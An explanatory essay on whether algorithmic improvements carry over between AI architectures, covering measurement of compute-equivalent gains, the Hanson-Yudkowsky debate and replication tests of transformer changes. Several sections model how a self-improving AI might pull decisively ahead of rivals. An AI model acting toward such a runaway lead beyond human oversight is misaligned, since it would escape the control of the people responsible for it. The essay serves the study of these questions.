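# Whether algorithmic improvements transfer between AI architectures, and what that means for self-improvement

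## What counts as an architecture, an improvement and a transfer

An algorithmic improvement is a change in software or method that lets an AI system perform as well with less computing power ("compute"), or better with the same compute. Some researchers hold that AI progress consists largely of many such improvements, each fitted to the details of one design. If they are right, a gain made in one design may shrink or disappear in another. The claim goes back at least to 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AI systems built differently would find it very hard to trade changes to their code.

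The claim matters most for a system that rewrites its own code. In a self-improvement loop, AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then do more of that work. How fast such a loop could run and who would benefit depend partly on whether an improvement found for today's version also works in a successor with a different design or in a rival's system. Economists and AI forecasters study these questions with growth models.

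### The parts of a model

A language model is a very large calculation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The architecture is the set of operations in this calculation, along with their order and inputs. The weights are the numbers that the operations use. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. A training program feeds text to the model, scores its predictions with a number called the loss, where lower is better, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model's learned content is whatever it acquires from data in this way and stores in its weights.

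The training recipe governs how those adjustments happen. It includes the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the changes are at each stage of training), the starting values of the weights, and regularization (measures that keep a model from memorizing its training text). The data are not part of the recipe, since the same recipe can run on good or bad text.

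The lowest layer is low-level code, the programs that carry out the arithmetic on a particular chip. For example, FlashAttention makes one common operation run faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that it saves time and energy without changing the number of arithmetic operations. Such gains are specific to one setup almost by definition. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), who says he is no expert on the subject, argues that engineers must keep redoing these optimizations as chips and model sizes change, and that each setup has a ceiling because a chip can't run above full capacity. These optimizations may also be a modest part of total gains. For a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes most of the time saved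 to fewer operations and comparatively little to low-level speed-ups.

For a system that rewrites "its own code", that code consists of the files that define the architecture, the training program with its recipe, the low-level code, and the programs that gather, filter or generate data. Writers on the subject often include more. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also counts prompting techniques and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that give it tools or link several copies together. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* includes every improvement other than more compute. The weights are not code in the narrower sense, because training produces them. A system that replaces its architecture therefore needs new weights, usually from a fresh training run,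 and may lose learned content stored in the old ones.

Whether two designs count as different architectures depends partly on how finely we distinguish between designs. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Architecture*, observes that developers "repeatedly start over with new architectures" instead of building on old ones. By contrast, Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, describes a modern open model as still a stack of attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalization layers, as in 2017, although almost every detail has changed. Hanson is discussing decades of varied AI systems, while Skarupke covers nine years of language models. The term "architecture family" fits both accounts. It means a group of designs that share a core mechanism, such as attention, recurrence or convolution (which slides a small filter along the input). The models Skarupke describes are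 many architectures within one family.

### How four designs process text

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward from each token to the next. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading recurrent design for language before 2017, the memory is a list of numbers whose length stays fixed however long the text is. At every token, the network computes three sets of gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that depend on the new token and the network's previous output. The forget gate multiplies the old memory entries, so a value near 0 erases an entry. The input gate scales the new information added to the memory, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the next stage of the calculation. Because the network must finish token 499 before it can start on token 500, it leaves much of a chip built for parallel work idle. The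 network also retains a fact from the first page only if hundreds of later updates leave it intact.

A transformer's core mechanism, attention, connects each token directly to the ones before it instead of keeping a running summary. For every token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. A feed-forward network, a small fixed sequence of multiplications, then transforms each token's result separately, and the next layer repeats these steps. During training, a layer can make all its comparisons at once, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates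 text. Because comparing queries and keys gives no information about order, designers also add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position.

Like an LSTM, a state-space model keeps a memory of fixed size, called the state, but it updates the state by a simpler rule. At step t the new state is h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t), where x(t) is the current input; a further multiplication turns the state into the output. The rule is linear in the state because A and B do not depend on the previous state, so a computer can group the steps and compute many of them in parallel. In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, A and B vary with the current token, so the model can retain some tokens for a long time and let others fade. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The core mechanism is recurrence, although training is far more parallel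 than an LSTM's. Some developers build hybrids that alternate state-space layers with attention layers.

A mixture-of-experts layer is a component of a larger design, usually a transformer. It replaces the usual single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. This lets the model hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. Training has to keep the router from sending nearly all tokens to the same few experts, and Gundlach and colleagues give this balancing as one reason the benefit is hard to measure in small models.

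### Measuring an improvement

Researchers compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. If a change improves the performance of a model trained with compute C, researchers estimate the training compute C′ that the unchanged design would need to match the improved performance. The gain is C′/C.

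Suppose a design needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain loss and, after a change, needs 5. The gain is 10/5, or 2x. If a second, independent change also halves the requirement, the design needs 2.5 units, and the combined gain is 4x. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing a 2x gain in terms of money, where a given result on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

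The assumption that improvements contribute independently does not hold up very well in experiments. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and reverted four of its features to older versions. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55x as efficient as the older one. They measured 1.33x from curves fitted across model sizes, and 2.7x when they compared individual training runs. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one of several parts that work together makes that part seem more valuable than it was. The models were tiny, but the result gives some support to the idea that a component's value depends on the other components, even within a single family of architectures.

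The gain can also change with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against compute. An improvement with a constant gain shifts the whole line to the left, whereas one whose gain depends on scale changes the line's slope.

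The algebra is short. Let the loss, above a floor that no model can get below, fall as a·C^(−α) for the old method and a′·C^(−α′) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′).

When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. They used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (weights), and it is uncertain whether the trend holds for much larger ones.

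### What can change when an improvement transfers

Transfer is the extent to which an improvement measured in one setting keeps its benefit in another. If the change that gave 2x reduces the compute needed in a second design only from 10 units to about 8.3, the gain there is 1.2x, a partial transfer. Because gains multiply, logarithms are the natural measure of how much transferred. Here, log 1.2 divided by log 2 is about 0.26, so roughly a quarter of the gain transferred. The shortfall compounds, so ten independent changes of this kind would yield 1,024x in the first design and about 6x in the second. A gain of 0.9x is a negative transfer, since the second design then needs about 11.1 units to reach a loss that took 10 without the change.

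Transfer sometimes can't be measured because the other architecture has no use for the improvement. For example, an LSTM takes in tokens in order, so a better positional encoding for transformers has no obvious place in it. A better optimizer, however, could in principle be used in all four designs.

The smallest change of setting is a new implementation, where another team uses the same family of architecture with its own code, recipe and data. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) raised the possibility that many published changes to the transformer rely on details that other implementations lack. Even for a widely used change, the measured gain varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 44 percent over the 2017 method for rotary encoding, a way of marking position that most current transformers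 use in some form. They contrast this with the 70 percent reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) and cite an earlier test that found 10 to 30 percent. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on the length of the text, which may account for some of the spread.

A change of architecture family replaces the core mechanism, and the claim about self-improvement mainly concerns transfer across such changes. The optimizer Adam is a suggestive case. It makes transformers more efficient to train, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or plain gradient descent instead. This is evidence of what practitioners chose, not a controlled comparison, because the LSTM teams also used different data and worked at smaller scales.

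The effect of an improvement can change with scale even when the design stays the same. Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. An improvement can also stop working as scale grows. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), one of the two changes that held up at 1.2 billion parameters made training collapse at 3 billion.

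The last kind is a change of task, where the same model is evaluated on something different. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a model on examples of people following instructions, and then on human preferences, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would. The same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. They warn that a gain on one benchmark does not measure a technique's overall usefulness, and they also define the gain relative to a model family. An improvement in loss may not transfer to practical tasks either. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* cites several studies in which perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, predicted accuracy on such tasks poorly.

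A result about one of these changes does not settle questions about another, because an improvement can fail for reasons unrelated to the change under study. Dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was part of the standard LSTM recipe of 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM on a large collection of web text, its best loss was 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. The architecture was the same, but there was now enough data that memorization was no longer much of a danger. If the team had tried dropout only in a transformer, they could easily have blamed the architecture for its failure.

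A successful test is also evidence only for the conditions it covered. An improvement that works in five transformer codebases has been shown to transfer between implementations, but not to another architecture family. One that helps both an LSTM and a transformer at 10 million parameters may still help less at 10 billion. A system that replaced its attention layers with recurrent ones would also need new low-level code and a new training recipe, and the tuning alone could take a long time. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field needed years to work out how best to scale transformers, and that other architectures might require similar effort. If an old improvement does badly in a new family, the reason may only be that nobody has tuned the new family yet.

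## The debate over whether improvements stay with the system that made them

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for several weeks on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how machine intelligence would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts, a transcript of a live debate from 2011, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. Both men expected AI to matter enormously, but they disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. According to a summary in the book, Hanson gave this a probability below 1 percent and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

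Much of the dispute was about whether AI projects would share their improvements. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky argued that the spread of knowledge across borders keeps the most advanced country from pulling steadily away from the rest, even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. China's economy was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because a useful mutation in one species could not spread to the other. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects looked more like species than like countries in this respect.

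### Yudkowsky's argument for local improvement

*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* starts by arguing that learned content is hard to transfer. A programmer in 2008 could download raw data, such as a database of chess games, but could not buy what another program had learned in a form that a new program could use. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this to last. Suppose two AIs with identical source code see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further concepts on top of it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Because both saw the same apple, they could match those two concepts and gradually build a common vocabulary, but this takes work even for identical programs and would take far more for AIs with different architectures. A developer will usually find it cheaper to give the new system the raw data and let it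 learn for itself, and falling compute prices make relearning cheaper still.

Yudkowsky then extended the conclusion from content to code, arguing that an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on a different program. He had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and he could hardly imagine knowledge being exchanged between any two of the architectures proposed there. If the field stayed like that, a system's improvements to itself would stay with it, and so would the further improvements that they made possible. He compared this to compound interest, since the system would keep all its gains and use them to find more.

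Yudkowsky allowed an exception for abstract ideas. A new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform might be worth selling. But only a few algorithms had ever spread widely in AI, and the buyer would have to understand the algorithm and engineer it into its own code. An AI that can do this can do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected runaway self-improvement to start before the world contained many such AIs. He also made an exception for AIs deliberately designed to trade with closely related AIs. He doubted that translation problems would delay a superintelligence for long.

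The step from learned content to code is probably the weakest in the argument. Learned content consists of numbers that mean little outside the network that holds them, although researchers have since found some ways to move it. Code describes a procedure, which an engineer can read and rewrite for another system. The optimizer Adam, for instance, takes only a few lines in any programming language. But an improvement that is easy to copy may still do little for the new system, and the post doesn't distinguish between how easily an improvement can be copied and how much it helps once copied.

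The argument also requires a period in which AIs can improve their own code but can't understand anyone else's. That is conceivable for a program that works by trial and error on its own parts, but seems less likely for one that learned to program by reading a great deal of other people's code. Until AIs exchange improvements themselves, human researchers, who already read each other's papers, can adapt improvements from one system to another.

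Yudkowsky also argued that humans would fall behind even if AIs traded code, content and insights freely. He called the barrier to sharing improvements with biological humans "essentially absolute", because the brain was not designed to be upgraded, has no documentation, and runs on hardware that has little in common with a computer. This argument does not depend on AIs having different architectures.

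### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that new technologies tend to appear in many forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail are among the forms that lost out. As people learn what works, the popular version gains users, and competitors start making smaller variations on it. Those who keep to an odd standard tend to end up on the margins. In Hanson's view, the variety Yudkowsky saw at conferences was typical of visionaries, who always take incompatible approaches, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code.

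In the 2011 debate, Hanson used the car industry to explain why he expected pressure toward compatibility in an economy of smart machines. An early inventor only had to build a car that ran. Once there was an industry, with suppliers, filling stations and repair shops, these parts had to fit together, and anyone whose product didn't fit was at a disadvantage.

Suppose that ten projects each find improvements that raise efficiency by 2 percent every month. If every project can use every improvement, each becomes 1.02^120, or about 10.8, times as efficient in a year. A project that works alone has only its own discoveries and becomes 1.02^12, or about 1.27, times as efficient. To keep up with the others, it would have to make discoveries ten times as fast. This is essentially Hanson's objection to the scenario of a small team with an AI in a basement. The team gives up everyone else's improvements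 by working alone, so it needs some other very large advantage to compensate.

Yudkowsky objected that a company willing to spend a bit more could keep its discoveries secret, as the US National Security Agency does. He said that research in 2011 was either public or proprietary, and that he knew of no group of companies that traded innovations with each other but not with outsiders. Hanson replied that secrets leak in every industry. A software company that settles in Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take some of its ideas to competitors, because it also benefits from ideas that leak from those competitors.

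An audience member then suggested that one key idea might leak more easily than a large body of knowledge whose parts are linked. Hanson answered that a team with thirty ideas of its own will usually face competitors with thirty different ones, so its overall lead stays small. This doesn't fully address the suggestion, because if the thirty ideas work well only in combination, a competitor who picks up five of them may gain very little. In an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the effects of four changes to a transformer did not multiply as expected, which suggests that such dependence is real, at least in very small models.

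Still, Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what was at stake. Early in the exchange, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, including shared standards and leaks, which narrow the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added differences in design, which widen the gap. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole world at once, unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those that early farmers and industrialists faced. He estimated that when farming spread, about half of the growth came from farmers taking over territory and half from neighbors who copied or married them. The disagreement was therefore largely about how much of one AI's improvement another could use.

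By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved somewhat toward Hanson's view on this. In a report that year, he granted that open-source chess programs had "undeniably" brought faster progress because their developers shared algorithmic improvements. This, together with Hanson's argument about standards, had persuaded him that a world of many AIs improving together was "not completely unthinkable". The chess example is good evidence that separate teams can use each other's work, but weaker evidence that improvements transfer between architectures. Nearly all of these programs searched ahead through possible moves and scored the positions they reached, so it was obvious where an improvement to the search would fit in each.

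Yudkowsky still thought it more likely that one system would pull ahead, mostly because he expected an AI that could do AI research to improve so quickly that a lead of a few days would become decisive before anyone could copy it. The incompatibility of designs influenced him "to a lesser degree", so showing that improvements transfer easily would weaken his forecast without refuting it.

### Many details, or details that fit only one design

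Hanson also doubted that one AI could leap ahead because of his view of what intelligence consists of. His favorite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood unusually early how computers could make a team more productive, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

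In 2011, Robin Hanson compared intelligence to a city. He said New York is a good city because of thousands of small things, and nobody could point to the one place that makes it good. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a definite design and function. He guessed that human-level AI would need about ten more major insights, and was confident that the number was neither one nor a thousand.

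Each side could point to a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could modify itself and had a simple, elegant design, but its improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge, and Hanson agreed. Lenat then began Cyc, a huge collection of knowledge meant to supply what Eurisko lacked. Yudkowsky pointed out that many years later Cyc did not seem to work even as well as Eurisko had. Two programs are too few to settle the debate, and neither closely resembles a modern language model.

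The claim that AI progress consists of many details, each fitted to one design, combines an idea from each side of this debate. Hanson thought progress came from many details, and saw this as a reason to expect that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought improvements were specific to particular designs, but expected a few large insights to matter most. Neither idea implies the other, and it is easy to find both small details and large insights that transfer between designs, as well as examples of each that don't.

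| | Useful in many designs | Useful in one design |
|---|---|---|
| **Many small improvements** | Thousands of corrections to a collection of training text, from which a transformer or an LSTM could learn | Many adjustments to low-level code that speed up one operation on one chip |
| **One large improvement** | Training a network by adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the loss | Positional encoding, which attention needs and an LSTM does not |

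Yudkowsky cited the experimental method, an example from outside AI, as a large idea that works almost everywhere, since chemists and biologists both rely on it. Hanson described the opposite case when he restated Yudkowsky's position after the 2011 debate. In that case, powerful insights into the architecture of thought would help only minds that had been rebuilt around them, so ordinary humans could not benefit.

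Large improvements may be somewhat more likely than small ones to transfer between architectures. Researchers usually state a large idea in abstract terms, which makes it easier to apply elsewhere, whereas they often arrive at a small adjustment by testing it with the other parts of one particular system. Counting improvements can't establish this connection, however. If a new model owes its advantage to a hundred small changes, we know that progress was gradual but not how many of those changes would have helped a recurrent network.

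### Rivals and successors

A self-improving system can pull ahead of its rivals if its improvements do not transfer to them, but its progress slows if those improvements do not transfer to its own later designs.

Consider rivals first, with gains again measured in logarithms. Let a leading project find improvements at a rate of a per month and a follower at a lower rate, b, and let a fraction t of each project's gains also work for the other. The leader then improves at a + t·b and the follower at b + t·a. Subtracting one from the other, the gap between them grows at

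(a − b)(1 − t).

The gap stops growing when t is 1, however much better the leader is at research, and grows at the full difference between the two rates when t is 0. In a self-improvement loop, the value of a would rise as the leader became more capable, so the gap would widen faster and faster.

For successors, suppose that a system has accumulated improvements worth a factor of G in its present design, and that a fraction s of them, again in logarithms, survives a move to a new one. The new design starts with G^s. It must therefore be better in itself by a factor of at least

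G^(1 − s)

before the move pays off. If the accumulated improvements are worth 100x and half of them survive, the system keeps 10x, and the new design needs a tenfold advantage of its own just to break even. The price rises with G, so the longer a system has refined one design, the more it costs to leave. The system may of course recover some of the loss later by tuning the new design.

The belief that improvements fit only one architecture can therefore lead to opposite forecasts. Someone thinking about rivals will expect one system to pull far ahead because the others can't use its improvements, while someone thinking about successors will expect self-improvement to stall whenever it requires a new architecture. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is about rivals, and he assumes that a system's gains remain useful to the system itself.

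That assumption matters a great deal in the scenario the two men were debating. In Hanson's account, an AI finds a powerful insight, restructures itself to take advantage of it, and then uses its greater ability to find the next insight and restructure itself again. Each restructuring puts some of the earlier gains at risk. The scenario requires improvements that are hard for rivals to use (low t) but that survive repeated rebuilding of the system that made them (high s).

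This could happen in several ways. Secrecy lowers t but not s, because a system still has access to its own discoveries. A system could also stay within its architecture family and choose only changes that fit what it already has, so it would rarely need to adapt old improvements to a new architecture. After a larger change, it could adjust them using its own records of why they worked, which a rival wouldn't have. But these advantages matter less when the obstacle is purely technical. A trick that depends on attention won't help a recurrent system, whether that system is a rival or a successor.

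If all the major projects instead use one design, improvements can pass easily between them, but changing the design would set every project back. Progress would be fairly even across the field as long as the shared design kept improving. This is close to what Hanson predicted in *Shared AI Wins*. He later remarked in *AI Architecture* that developers repeatedly start over, and in such a world each new start may throw away part of what the field had built up.

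### Did the transformer settle the argument?

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions from the debate that could by then be checked. It compared how surprised a believer in each view would have been by what happened. On sharing improvements, it gave the point clearly to Hanson, because developers had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. A real improvement to the transformer would now help with language, speech recognition and image analysis. Overall, the essay judged Hanson's record slightly better than Yudkowsky's, but noted that the sample was small.

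Readers disputed this in the comments. One suspected that the essay had misunderstood Yudkowsky's point about sharing code, and that he had not been talking about what happens when someone discovers an improvement to transformers. Another thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for the related point about learned content, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing anything from old ones. Whether progress had come from a few insights or from many was also disputed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leaned toward many, citing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the central idea of the transformer was very simple and that most of the difference between the two models came from compute and engineering. A later reviewer was more critical of the whole exercise, writing that if people still argue over whether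 a prediction came true after the time for checking it has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

Hanson was right on the narrow question of whether AI designs would converge, although not quite for the reasons he gave. He expected the field to converge around shared content and had high hopes for Cyc. In *Shared AI Wins*, he called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". That now looks wrong, because the field standardized on an architecture that learns from enormous amounts of ordinary text.

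It is less clear that Yudkowsky was wrong about transfer. He had argued that if every project has an incompatible architecture, self-improvements will stay with the project that made them. His forecast failed because projects did not keep incompatible architectures, so this conditional claim was barely tested. When another laboratory or a team working on images adopts a change to the transformer, the improvement moves to a new implementation or task, but not to a different architecture family.

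Convergence may even be a sign that improvements transfer poorly between designs. Suppose nine of the ten projects use one design and the tenth uses another. If improvements transfer fully, the tenth project loses nothing by using a different design, and all ten become 10.8 times as efficient in a year. If only a quarter of each gain transfers, the nine still become about 9 times as efficient, but the tenth becomes only about 2.2 times as efficient. The less improvements transfer, the more reason the tenth has to switch to the majority's design. Hanson's own explanation of convergence, in which the popular approach becomes locked in and odd standards lose out, works best if holdouts can't make full use of others' discoveries.

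The field's convergence on the transformer is only weak evidence that improvements don't transfer between architectures, because the transformer could have become dominant for other reasons. It trains efficiently on chips designed for parallel work, and copying a successful design takes less work than developing a new one. The field might have settled on the transformer even if improvements transferred perfectly. Researchers can find out how well improvements transfer only by putting the same change into several designs and measuring its effect in each.

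For a system that improves its own code, the distinction would start to matter when it found a better core mechanism than the one everyone else was using. Whether a successor to today's language models will require such a break is disputed. If it does, and if transfer is poor, the system would lose part of its own accumulated gains and much of the benefit of other developers' work. Rivals who stayed with the old design could, in turn, make little use of the system's later discoveries. They could catch up by adopting the new design, if they knew what it was. When transformers replaced LSTMs, no company was left as the only one with the better architecture, and one likely reason is that the transformer's inventors published it.

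## Tests of the same change in other transformer implementations

If improvements depend on the details of one design, some should fail when another team builds them into its own transformer. Sharan Narang and colleagues, then at Google, ran the first large test of this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Researchers had published many changes to the transformer in the about three years since its invention, and Narang's team wanted to know why the most widely used models had adopted so few of them.

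### Fifty variants in one codebase

The team rewrote the published changes in a single codebase, built on Google's Mesh TensorFlow library, and compared each with the same baseline, a transformer with 223 million parameters. The baseline has the older two-part form, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. The results cover 51 variants. Some alter a small part, such as the activation function (a simple nonlinear step inside the feed-forward network) or the normalization that rescales numbers between layers. Others share weights between layers, trade depth against width, or replace attention altogether.

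The team trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text to fill in missing passages. They then trained it further on three tasks: SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), news summarization and question answering. Separately, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. With a few exceptions, they kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation close to the baseline's. They used the same training recipe throughout, except for a different optimizer in two variants. To measure chance variation, they repeated the first eighth of training five times per variant. The baseline's loss at that point had a standard deviation of 0.005. They completed the full training run only once per variant.

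| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU (gated activation) | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMS normalization | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
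| Mixture of softmaxes (blends several output predictions) | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 |
| Transparent attention (extra links between layers) | 223 | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 |
| Dynamic convolution (replaces attention) | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.30 | 17.03 |
| Universal Transformer (reuses one layer) | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 |

Eight of the 51 variants finished with a loss more than 0.02 below the baseline's, 18 were within 0.02 of it, and 25 were more than 0.02 above it. Five of the eight best variants are versions of one small change, a gated activation, in which one part of the feed-forward calculation multiplies another. The other three have about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline, though they use only some of those parameters for each token.

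This count somewhat overstates the failures, because several variants were meant to save resources. Sharing one set of weights across all layers cut the model to 65 million parameters, and the Funnel Transformer needed only about a sixth of the baseline's operations. Measuring compute-equivalent gain would have counted that saving in the Funnel Transformer's favor, but the team compared losses without converting them into compute.

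Narang and colleagues sorted the changes that helped into three groups: minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, and changes that researchers had originally developed in Mesh TensorFlow. The last group suggests that improvements work best in the code where they began, but the losses give this only limited support. Nine variants came from that codebase: two mixture-of-experts designs and seven versions of the Synthesizer, which replaces or supplements attention with other learned patterns. Only the two mixture-of-experts designs clearly lowered the loss, and they also had far more parameters. The four Synthesizers that kept ordinary attention had losses close to the baseline, although they did better on SuperGLUE, and the three that dropped it did clearly worse. Inventors of the Switch Transformer and the Synthesizer also co-wrote the paper, so any advantage may have come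 partly from the people rather than the code.

### Noise, tuning or implementation

One explanation for so many disappointing results is that the original gains were never real. A lucky run or a badly trained baseline can make a useless change look good, and journals and conferences rarely publish changes that did nothing. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, a 2026 follow-up from the Chinese company Tencent, illustrates how easily this happens. If researchers test 19 useless changes and accept a 5 percent risk of error on each, they have a 62 percent chance of finding at least one apparent improvement. Chance variation in the 2021 retest can't explain most of the clear failures, because many trailed by 0.1 or more, but it could easily account for the small differences on either side of the baseline.

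Another possibility is that the gains were real but needed different training settings. Narang's team tested this on one variant, the Universal Transformer, by training it in 25 different configurations. Only two improved on its first result. The best lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap to the baseline's 2.182.

The team also argued that if settings were the main obstacle, a few more of the changes should have worked by chance with the shared settings. This argument is weaker than it looks because those settings came from T5, an earlier Google model very similar to the baseline. The baseline therefore probably started near its best settings, while a changed model would more often start away from its own. Two variants did so badly with the shared optimizer that the team gave them Adam instead, and they still did worse than the baseline.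 The team replied that a really useful change shouldn't need delicate tuning. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to adopt, but some of the changes might still have worked with retuning.

The third explanation, which the team found plausible, is that the gains depended on details of the original implementations. The team had asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. This makes simple programming errors less likely, but even when a change is coded correctly, the rest of the implementation can still differ from the original.

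An appendix to the paper offers a more direct test, although the authors don't present it as one. They reran nearly all the variants after replacing the baseline's method of marking word positions with an older one. SwiGLU's advantage in final loss rose from 0.049 to 0.059, and the Switch Transformer's from 0.080 to 0.090. The other mixture-of-experts design's advantage fell by about two-thirds, from 0.053 to 0.019. Using the same table of word vectors for the decoder's input and output had lowered the loss by 0.011, but now raised it by 0.006. Each case had only one full run, so the smaller shifts may be chance. Still, changing the position method left two of the largest gains intact and apparently removed most of another.

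The main experiment shows that a change failed in this codebase with these settings, but it can't distinguish between the three explanations. Someone would have to rerun the original code against a well-tuned baseline to find out whether the original gain was real, and retune the change in the new code to find out whether the settings were to blame. The team did this retuning for only one variant.

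The Tencent researchers used a more modern baseline with 1.2 billion parameters and a better check on noise, but they also kept the recipe fixed. They measured average accuracy on 12 tasks, where the baseline scored 48.3 percent and varied by about 0.2 points between repeated runs. Of the 19 changes, six raised the score by more than twice that amount, seven made no clear difference and six lowered it. Only two of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the larger was 0.9 points. Replacing the function that turns attention scores into proportions lowered accuracy by 16 points.

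Some of this apparent failure arose because the new baseline already included SwiGLU, one of the best changes in 2021, which left new activation functions less to improve. The changes also did better in larger models than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising changes completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, the researchers trained that baseline only once, so one unlucky run would have made all seven look good.

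One failure in the Tencent test shows how code can limit transfer. HyperConnections, which carries several parallel streams of information between layers, lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and made training collapse at 3 billion. Its inventors had reported good results with a version that also mixes the streams before each layer. The shared code had no place for this step, so the team tested a reduced version, and it is unclear whether the idea itself failed or only this implementation of it.

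### Optimizers with equally tuned baselines

Later tests of optimizers come closer to separating the explanations, because researchers retuned both the new optimizer and the baseline. An optimizer is also relatively easy to move between codebases, since it doesn't change the model's architecture.

The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam. It gives each weight its own step size, based on running averages of the weight's gradient (the direction and strength of the correction it needs) and of the gradient's square. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Muon, the best-known alternative, treats a layer's weights as one matrix. It averages the recent gradients and then adjusts the resulting matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, instead of being dominated by a few. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites an earlier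 result that Muon needs only half as much compute as AdamW.

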